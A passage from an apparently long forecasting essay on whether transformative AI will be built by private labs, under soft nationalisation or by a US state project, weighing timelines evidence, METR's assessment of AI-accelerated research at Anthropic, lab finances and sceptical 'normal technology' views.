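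It also shows two weaknesses. The government learned about the labs' progress on encryption from the labs themselves, so a lab that kept quiet might have escaped the request. VandeHei also couldn't establish whether all the labs stopped. Informal pressure works best on a company that wants to stay on good terms with Washington, and a company that thinks it is months from superintelligence might care less about that.

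### Can the prediction fail?

If soft nationalisation includes reporting rules, defence contracts and golden shares, it is hard to imagine a future without it. Most large American industries are already subject to at least one such measure. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, must approve every new medicine before it goes on sale, but people don't usually call Pfizer partly nationalised.

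People also use the term for different things. The R Street Institute applies "soft" nationalisation to equity stakes and profit-sharing, so a passive holding would count but a federal veto over training might not. Manifold uses its own checklist to define the soft version. Someone who gives soft nationalisation an 80% chance may only be predicting that AI will become a regulated industry.

Supporters concede that contracts and routine oversight alone don't amount to soft nationalisation, and say the term describes a range of policies. That is a reasonable way to describe policy, but a forecast needs boundaries. The test for a centralised state project already sets the upper boundary.

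A sensible lower boundary for soft nationalisation is a binding government power over something that happens inside the lab before release, such as training, internal use, choice of staff or custody of the weights. A power is binding if the lab can't refuse without breaking the law or losing something essential. By this standard, a drug company that pursues whatever research it likes in its own laboratories is an ordinary regulated firm, while a submarine builder whose engineers all need security clearances is under soft nationalisation.

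The United States in December 2026 is probably just below that line, although VandeHei's account, if accurate, puts it close. The Cairo Review uses a looser standard and describes soft nationalisation as already under way. Both descriptions fit the same facts, but soft nationalisation is still an open question only under the stricter standard, where it deserves a lower probability.

### A stage or a resting point?

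Soft control might also lead to a state project, because each form of control makes the next easier to impose. Once researchers have clearances and the weights are in a guarded building, the government has done much of the preparation for a takeover. If it could also claim most of the country's computing power, as discussed above, it might not need a formal takeover. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats whether a public-private partnership would later become a fully national project as an open research question.

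Proponents usually reply that limited powers remove the motive for a takeover. A government that can already vet staff and block dangerous releases gains less from owning the company. The defence industry has stayed in private hands for decades on roughly these terms. The labs also have reason to make the arrangement work, since a modest concession may protect them from a larger one. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* says that decisions about the pace of AI shouldn't be left to any one lab.

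The government became General Motors' majority owner when it rescued the company but sold its last shares in 2013, so even majority ownership can be temporary. But Klaassen notes that the recent stakes are not rescues and have no exit strategy. Persuasion's *A New State Capitalism* warns against assuming that a future Democratic administration would undo them all, because the return of industrial policy began under Biden.

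A forecast depends more on how far the process has got when transformative AI arrives than on where it ends. A simple calculation shows this. Suppose that development is lab-led at the end of 2026 and has a 25% chance each year of moving to soft nationalisation. The annual chance of then moving to a state project might be 10% if soft nationalisation is a stage, or 2% if it is a resting point. Assume also that development never moves backwards and moves at most one step a year.

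| Transformative AI arrives at the end of | Lab-led | If a stage: soft / state | If a resting point: soft / state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 56% | 41% / 3% | 43% / under 1% |
| 2030 | 32% | 57% / 12% | 66% / 2% |
| 2035 | 8% | 52% / 40% | 82% / 10% |
| 2040 | 2% | 35% / 63% | 80% / 18% |

The yearly rates are invented, and a real crisis could move things two steps in a month, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Whether soft control is temporary or lasting hardly matters if transformative AI arrives in 2028, because there is too little time to move past it, but by 2040 it determines which outcome is more likely. Someone who is sure that the state will eventually take over can still consistently expect soft nationalisation in the early 2030s.

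### Who decides about training?

As described earlier, controlling a model's release is not the same as controlling its training, and this is a problem for this position too. By the time a lab submits a model for a 30-day review, it may already have used that model to train a more capable successor. Control over release would delay products but leave the company in charge of building transformative AI, so the outcome would be lab-led.

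One reply is that control over release also gives influence over training, because a lab that can't sell its models will struggle to pay for the next one. That is true of a company that depends on sales, but much less true of one whose investors will wait for returns and whose system is worth more used inside the lab than sold.

A better reply is that the state can influence training through cloud providers. The Cairo Review suggests that these companies may become quasi-regulators of frontier AI. Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to the problem that led to the temporary restriction on Fable 5. If a handful of firms supply the computing for large training runs, the government can pressure them, or require permits for their chips, without intervening in the labs directly.

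The reported request over encryption is also relevant because it concerned research, long before any release. In 2024, some supporters of soft nationalisation predicted that Washington would avoid slowing American AI research unless China agreed to slow down too. If VandeHei is right, the government was more willing to interfere with research than they expected, though only in one narrow area and without a clear power to enforce the request.

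This objection weakens the position more than the other two. Permits for training runs and chips show that the state could take charge of training while leaving the labs private, but not that it will do so before a lab builds a transformative system. Some of the probability that people assign to soft nationalisation should therefore go to lab-led development.

### What would prove it wrong

The case for soft nationalisation would fail if a lab built a transformative system while officials had only voluntary access. Another security shock that gave the government no binding powers would be a warning sign. After Mythos, the government could plausibly say that it needed time. But if a Chinese breakthrough or a serious AI-enabled attack on American infrastructure led only to another voluntary channel, it would be hard to maintain that growing security fears lead to more government control.

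The soft nationalisation forecast would also be wrong if the government went straight to a state project. Supporters expect officials to try permits, clearances and board seats before a takeover. A president who merged the labs after a single frightening briefing, without trying most of those measures, would have behaved as Aschenbrenner predicted. If the merger followed years of failed half-measures, supporters would have been right that government control would grow gradually, but anyone who had forecast soft nationalisation as the final outcome would still have been wrong.

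A third possibility is that state control depends on elections rather than AI capabilities. The repeal of Biden's reporting rule fits that pattern. If the next president scrapped the 30-day channel and sold the government's stakes while models kept improving, party politics would predict state control better than the list of triggers does.

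## The case that private labs get there first

A lab could build superintelligence while officials still have only the access to its work that it grants voluntarily. People who expect this can accept that the US government will eventually want control and still think it will move too late.

### What a state project needs first

Before a state project can train anything, a president has to approve it, Congress has to fund it, and several hundred researchers have to agree to join. The project also needs an enormous computing cluster, and the government's own machines would be a modest start. CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, described plans for nine new supercomputers at three national laboratories. The largest AI machine will have 100,000 Nvidia processors, and even that one is a joint design with the software company Oracle.

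Officials could skip most of these steps by taking over a company's training run in place and keeping a copy of the model. That would count as a state project under the test in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, even if the government stepped in halfway through. Speed is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a new government laboratory would build superintelligence first, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a government could do so through an emergency order.

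But the fastest routes are also the most coercive. Workshop participants thought the government would prefer gentler options that let it draw on talent from across the private sector, and negotiating a consortium of rival companies takes longer than signing an order. Officials will probably choose one of the slower routes unless something frightens them.

### A forecast for 2027

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a forecast that would leave governments very little time to act. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no large deliberate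 slowdown in development. Three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the group's other forecasters, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The main reason for the change was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

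Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (four-fifths of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74). That would put the company five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

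| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that show a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of the models' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
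| Extrapolation of staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods rely on evidence about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's figure is also uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes models from other labs. If 1.4x is right and AI again accounts for four-fifths of it, the part due to AI is only about 1.3x.

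The group's dates have also moved. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change in their timelines. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the original scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The group is right to revise its forecasts as the evidence changes, but a forecast that moved by more than a year in three months could move back. It makes sense to treat 2027 as a serious possibility and to keep a good deal of probability on later years.

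### How far is it to a tenfold speed-up?

A doubling of overall progress can't be compared directly with AIR-10, the tenfold threshold in the IAPS workshop, because the two figures measure different things. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, shows how to convert one into the other in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Models improve because companies use more computing power for training and because researchers find better algorithms. If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, that progress has to more than double for total progress to double. If algorithms normally contribute half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast, since half of one plus half of three is two. If they contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range is about 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because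 the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model that weights the two equally, so progress grows with the square root of labour when computing power stays fixed. Making progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates that the speed-up would take perhaps ten times as much labour today. Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

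Whether this means that Anthropic is close to AIR-10 depends on how much computing power the definition allows. Anderson-Samways and Delaney would compare ten weeks of unaided work with one week alongside the AI, but they don't specify how much computing power each team gets. If the one-week team may use as much in total as the ten-week team, a tenfold gain in labour is enough, and Anthropic may be nearly there. If both teams get the same amount per week, Cotra's square-root rule implies that the one-week team would need a hundredfold gain in labour. The second reading fits the definition better, since the definition requires ten times the research progress, not ten times the effort. On that reading, Anthropic is still well short, at two to three times the progress.

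A private lab could reach AIR-10 and still not be the one to build superintelligence. In one of the simple models that Lifland and colleagues cite, by Tom Davidson, superintelligence is about a year away at that point if better software alone can keep the acceleration going. A lab could automate its research in mid-2027 and lose control of the project to the government before the end of the year. For a private lab to get there first, officials would have to miss the AIR-10 milestone and then stay out for some months afterwards, when the company's progress should be much harder to ignore.

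### Would officials notice?

Several participants in the workshop thought the government might act too late because AIR-10 lacks "attention-grabbing features". Research inside a company gets faster month by month, and there may be no particular day when outsiders have to respond, as there is with a missile test or a power cut.

Anthropic's reports illustrate the problem. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. When METR published its assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it did so to protect information that could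 help other developers.

Warnings may also reach officials late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published this view on 5 November, nearly four months later. If a superhuman AI researcher might be less than a year away, a four-month delay would use up much of the warning time officials have.

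Federal testing may also be measuring the wrong capabilities. FAS, an American science-policy organisation, notes that the classified assessments under the June 2026 executive order are for cyber capabilities. A model that is very good at AI research will probably be good at hacking too, since both depend on writing code, but a hacking score won't show how quickly the model's makers are building its successor. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these research abilities are becoming harder to measure.

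Still, the labs are not hiding the speed-up. Anthropic warned investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is a year in which AI produces as much progress as two years at the 2018–2024 pace. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it, while Anthropic maintains that no existing model has been shown to do so. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's finding the day it appeared, so White House officials could have read it then.

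So the argument from secrecy is fairly weak, at least for Anthropic. A better argument is that officials know about the acceleration but can't judge how serious it is, and nothing forces them to decide. IFP wants Congress to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. Going by the figures in its filing, Anthropic spends more than that on computing and infrastructure every day. The public also depends on the labs' cooperation for much of what it knows, and a less forthcoming lab might reach the threshold first.

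### Who has the money?

The Manhattan Project needed the state because no company would have paid for it, whereas frontier AI attracts private money on a scale that governments would struggle to match. The figures below come from two articles about the same Anthropic filing, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), which appeared in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

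| Anthropic's finances | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 17 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | 1.4 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | 567 million |
| Computing and infrastructure costs, third quarter of 2026 | About 9.9 billion |
| Cash, short-term investments and available credit | 146.6 billion |
| Total spending commitments, mostly for computing | 895.4 billion |
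| Commitments due by September 2027 | About 69.8 billion |
| Commitments that are conditional or can still be cancelled | About 213.8 billion |

Anthropic has about twice as much money available as it has promised to spend in the next year, so it probably won't need public money to build superintelligence if that happens in 2027 or 2028. A state project would need a large appropriation, which the workshop's participants listed as one of the obstacles. It would also have to be run at least as well as the best of several competing labs, which funding can't guarantee.

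The state's main advantages over the labs are the legal power over suppliers and chips described earlier and better protection against spies. These could speed up a project, but the labs don't need them to finish one.

The labs' financial position looks less secure over a longer period. Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on whether its partners can borrow money, complete their facilities and obtain regulatory approval. 吕 reports that investors were considering a valuation of about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, down from earlier expectations of about $2 trillion, and that OpenAI had cut the target for its new funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. If credit became scarce in 2029, labs might ask for federal loans, and the government could demand a say over training in return. The argument from money is therefore strongest if superintelligence arrives soon.

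### Officials who would rather not

Adam Thierer made the ideological case against a takeover in June 2026, in the R Street Institute commentary mentioned earlier. He argues that markets show which ideas work, because firms try different products and business models and most of the bad ones fail. A government that owned part of the AI industry would replace that process with political decisions about which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He objects to equity stakes and profit-sharing as well as outright ownership, and thinks broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulation could deal with the real problems.

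This is a good argument when nobody knows which approach will succeed and failures do little harm, but it is weaker if a failure could be a system that its makers can't control. For a forecast, whether Thierer is right matters less than whether people in power agree with him, and many do. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that overly restrictive policy would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary White House accord described earlier. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

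This agreement has limits. Thierer names conservative populists and national security hawks among those he argues against, and reports that senior Trump officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about shares or profits. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. Officials who dislike government control in principle may still accept it when they want revenue or feel threatened.

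### Speed might frighten the government into action

Short timelines could also make the government act sooner. AI that can replace the best researchers would presumably be alarming in other ways, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the weights. Aschenbrenner expects fear of Chinese theft to be one of the reasons the US government acts. A forecaster who starts to expect superintelligence three years sooner but leaves the government's reaction time unchanged has probably made a mistake.

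The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The government responded to Mythos in only about two months, but with a voluntary channel. METR's assessment in early November was arguably a more important warning than Mythos. At the end of that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still proposing that the government be able to block dangerous training runs, which suggests the government had no clear power to do so.

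On this record, officials could act quickly but chose not to impose much, which supports the argument from ideology more than the argument from speed. The distinction matters because an election or a serious attack can change within weeks how willing officials are to intervene, while building a government laboratory takes longer.

If the next serious shock produces a binding rule within a month or two, fear is probably shortening the government's reaction time, and the private outcome becomes less likely even if superintelligence is close. If the shock produces another voluntary agreement, a lab will probably still be in charge in 2027. The private outcome would also become less likely if federal testers began to measure how much AI speeds up research inside each lab, because they could then raise the alarm before a visible disaster. A major AI-enabled cyberattack before research is fully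 automated would give officials a reason to intervene in time, but the same attack six months later might come too late.

### If the labs slow themselves down

Labs might also give the government more time by slowing down. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing very rapidly since the summer and that companies had to slow the pace. He followed it in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and some voluntary measures. Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by six weeks. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

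These measures cause very little delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the superhuman researcher by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Two extra months could give a government enough time to issue an emergency order, but hardly enough to set up a new state project.

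A longer slowdown would need other companies to join, or the most cautious lab would fall behind. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, and Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development. But Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. Voluntary restraint might even make state control less likely, since a president who dislikes regulation can cite it as proof that no law is necessary.

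Amodei's proposals for legislation could matter far more than his delays. He wants compulsory testing, outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and a government that can block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. Congress may well ignore him. But if it passed such a law before a lab built superintelligence, officials would have binding power over training. That would be soft nationalisation, requested by one of the companies being regulated.

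## The case that the transformative AI view is wrong

The three cases so far differ on politics, but all rest on the premise that within a decade or two somebody will build an AI system so powerful that it matters who was in charge of it. If that premise is false, Aschenbrenner, the supporters of soft nationalisation and the people who expect a private lab to get there first are all wrong. Arguing about what the US government will do won't reveal that mistake, so a forecaster has to assign some probability to the premise being false.

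Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are probably the best-known critics of the transformative AI view. In a 2025 guide to their views in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that their picture of the future and the one in *AI 2027* are each coherent, but that a compromise between them may not be. If they are wrong, they expect to be wrong "wholesale", and the same presumably applies to their opponents. Someone who is 80% confident in the *AI 2027* picture should therefore give the other 20% to futures in which nothing of the kind happens, rather than push every date back by a few years.

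### Three ways to be wrong

AI progress might stall. Newport (2026) argues the strongest version of this view in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. The labs hope that AI will work out the rest for itself, but he dismisses this as an idea that futurists have been repeating since the 1960s.

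Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, lists some milder possibilities in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. The world may run short of computing power around 2028. Models may need a way of learning continuously that written notes can't replace. Progress may also be harder at the top of the human range, because there is less expert work to train on.

Alternatively, capabilities might keep improving while their effects spread slowly. A lab could then pass AIR-10, the tenfold research speed-up, while the economy changed no faster than it did during electrification. A forecasting question about AIR-10 by 2036 would resolve yes even though one about transformative AI by the same year resolved no.

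The remaining possibility is that AI becomes very powerful without any single system being decisive. Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, accepts that very powerful AI is coming but sees "a continuum rather than a discrete point". In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise one of their essays as claiming that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If they are right, companies might still build the models that gradually transform the economy. That outcome would count as lab-led, but it would matter little which company had been first.

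Transformative AI could also arrive later than forecast because governments pause its development, even if the forecasts are right about the technology. Alexander gives about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes too powerful for people to stop. He thinks a good pause could last 20 to 50 years. He assumes no such pause in his dates for AI, so a forecaster who adopts them has to account for that possibility separately.

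### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but compare it to electricity and the internet. Narayanan has since described it as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. Strictly speaking, then, they expect transformative AI, but they deny that it will come suddenly or from one system in one laboratory.

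"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from research to economic effects into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Individuals and firms then decide whether to adopt the products, and wider use may depend on new laws and new ways of organising companies. Each stage has its own speed limit. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

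Narayanan (2026) applied the argument to programming in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July. Software engineers decide what to build, then write and debug the code, then deliver and maintain a product they can answer for. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly, the other two-thirds would still take as long, so the whole job would go at most 1.5 times as fast.

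He also distinguishes accuracy from reliability. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks, and always the same 70%, a company can hand those tasks over. If it instead fails at random three times in ten on every task, someone has to check all its work. His team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

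Greater intelligence wouldn't remove all these limits. A new medicine may need thousands of volunteers and 10 to 15 years of trials, however intelligent its designer. Nobody will forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because small errors in a chaotic system grow too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many tasks have similar limits. They also think AI acting alone should be compared with people using AI, since better tools make people more capable too. This is why they call superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent.

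Their position on self-improving AI has shifted. In 2025 they said that the field was nowhere close to it and that their framework would hold even if it arrived. By July 2026 Narayanan took seriously the possibility that a company would achieve it within a year, and he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. He still doubts that self-improvement would cause one. He treats self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate developments, none of which implies the others. He expects self-improvement to help most where a computer can check the result, as with a model's speed, and least with creativity, which nobody knows how to test properly.

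In September, Narayanan responded to a chart from Anthropic showing how much of its research work AI was doing. He argued that even if AI did every task that someone could specify, people would still do the work between those tasks that nobody can specify, and they would set the pace. But he accepted that human control could fail under "full" self-improvement, a closed loop without people, and he wants regulators to concentrate on it. This concession is important because the labs are trying to get close to such a loop.

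The argument that AI will spread slowly is a good one for offices and hospitals, but it applies much less to the case for state control. The 2025 essay explicitly excludes military AI, which is what Aschenbrenner's argument is mostly about. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledged in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that an attacker can do harm with a technology before organisations adopt it. AI could therefore shift the balance of power long before it has a measurable effect on productivity.

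Alexander also objects that AI may be able to organise its own adoption. A company that bought computers in the 1980s needed technicians, specialist software and staff training. An AI that could do most office work could provide all of that itself, starting the day after the customer signed. Regulation would still slow adoption, and Alexander considers it the strongest reason to expect a long delay.

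Part of the dispute may be about words. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan described a fairly near future where chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI. Many people would call such a system artificial general intelligence. If Narayanan considers that future normal, he and his opponents disagree less about what AI will be able to do than about how quickly institutions will let AI do it.

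### The record of late 2026

A stall in AI progress looks much less likely than it did a year ago. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard optimisation problems. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019.

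Sceptics of AI's capabilities have a poor forecasting record too. Williams recalls that in 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI won gold in July 2025.

The proofs also count against one of Narayanan's more specific claims. In July he said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, though he called his explanations hypotheses. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. But a computer can check a proof, so the proofs don't count against Narayanan's distinction between checkable and uncheckable work.

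The evidence on AI research is more mixed, and it bears on one kind of stall, in which AI helps researchers but can't replace their ideas. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The agents fell short in areas including creativity and judgment, but Narayanan leaves these weaknesses out of his argument because the agents might improve soon. He worries more about what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse because researchers who use similar models tend to end up with similar ideas. He suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hold back companies that rely on AI for their research.

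All of this is consistent with METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, because AI may be greatly speeding up researchers who still supply the ideas. If so, progress could stay fast for years without runaway acceleration, and Newport would be right about self-improvement even though he underrates how far current methods can go.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. This is strong evidence against a stall in AI progress. It is weaker evidence against slow spread, because the client has already decided what to make and written a brief, and because the client can't know in advance which projects the agent will fail.

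Workplaces that have already adopted AI are a better test of whether it spreads slowly. In 2025 many people expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. According to Narayanan, many companies had basically reached that point by September 2026, but they still needed engineers and were releasing software only moderately faster. In his July keynote, he said that companies that had rushed to automate business processes were running into problems, including legal liability when an agent deletes important data. He expects agents that work alongside people to remain much more successful for now, though he hopes that better reliability will make automation easier. His translation example is less convincing. He says the number of translators has stayed roughly stable although AI nearly matched them almost a decade ago, but the 2025 essay listed translators among the few occupations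 with substantial job losses.

Recent economic statistics are weak evidence for or against the transformative AI view. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in May that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, but people who expect a sudden change in 2027 would also have expected fairly ordinary figures in early 2026. Kokotajlo's forecasting record may be more informative. Narayanan and Kapoor call his 2021 predictions about AI technology up to 2026 "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that he conceded this. People who are good at forecasting AI capabilities may be much worse at forecasting their social effects.

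Little of the recent evidence bears on whether one system will be decisive. OpenAI and Anthropic produced their famous proofs within weeks of each other, which suggests that neither is far ahead. But on the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 scored about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A lead like that matters little if rivals close it in a few months, unless the leader uses the time to automate its own research.

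### What governments would do anyway

Governments would take a close interest in AI companies even if AI turned out to be no more important than electricity. They might buy minority stakes for a share of the profits. Armed forces buy any useful software, and regulators respond to fraud, accidents and lost jobs. The Department of Energy's nine new supercomputers, which CSET described, would be useful for ordinary science either way.

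Kapoor and Narayanan use earlier technologies to show that fear of misuse can lead to harsher measures. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always be able to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Terrorism after the invention of dynamite also helped expand the FBI's surveillance.

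Kapoor and Narayanan expect similar pressure over AI. Governments can stop the spread of nuclear weapons partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but the techniques for building AI are widely known. If a government tried to keep dangerous models out of circulation, its restrictions would fail and it would keep adding new ones, such as licences for new models or limits on publishing model weights. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen possible targets, for example by helping hospitals to fix their software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. But that needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can invoke the Defense Production Act. Soft nationalisation could therefore happen even if AI remains a normal technology.

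Government stakes, contracts and new rules should change a forecast only slightly. Suppose someone is 75% confident that transformative AI is coming, and thinks these measures have an 80% chance of appearing if she is right and a 60% chance if she is wrong. When they appear, Bayes' rule raises her confidence to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 80%. The numbers are invented, but the change is small for any measure that governments would probably take whether or not transformative AI is coming.

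A full Manhattan-style project would be stronger evidence, but it would mainly show what officials believed. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. A president can act on that belief whether or not it is true. Officials may have seen classified results that justify a project, but they may also have believed the labs' marketing, in which case the state could end up owning several laboratories and enormous data centres without a transformative system.

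### How likely is it?

In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo gave the best-known estimate of a stall, a 10–20% chance that AI progress will hit a long plateau. This matches the 80–90% chance he gives to artificial general intelligence within a decade.

He doesn't appear to have published a new plateau figure since. A new one would probably be lower, given that his group expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. One reason for his caution in 2025 was a METR study in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had made them faster. METR's recent work at Anthropic suggests the opposite.

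Alexander's estimates, from June 2026 or earlier, show how much the answer depends on the definition. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. The remaining 25% is partly for the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". He then gives a 25% chance that it will take less than three years for AI to actually do half of those jobs, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten.

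Those numbers also imply estimates for the end of 2035, if we spread his probabilities evenly between the dates he gives and treat the two delays as independent.

| Source and date | What has to be true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, September 2025 | AI progress hits a long plateau | 10–20% |
| Alexander, by June 2026 | No AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2045 | 25% |
| Calculated from Alexander | No AI can do them by the end of 2035 | About 48% |
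| Calculated from Alexander | AI isn't doing half of them by the end of 2035 | About 81% |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | Transformation takes decades | No figure; their "median outcome" |
| Newport, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligence | No figure; stated as fact |

A looser definition gives a much smaller probability of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on which forecasters gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, leaving 5% for failure. The question defines parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, all of which a model could pass without changing the economy.

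Most of these estimates were made before the proofs and the METR assessment of October and November. That evidence is a good reason to lower Alexander's 48%, which is about what AI can do, but a much weaker reason to lower the 81%, which also depends on how quickly employers and regulators let AI do it.

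## What forecasters and prediction markets have estimated

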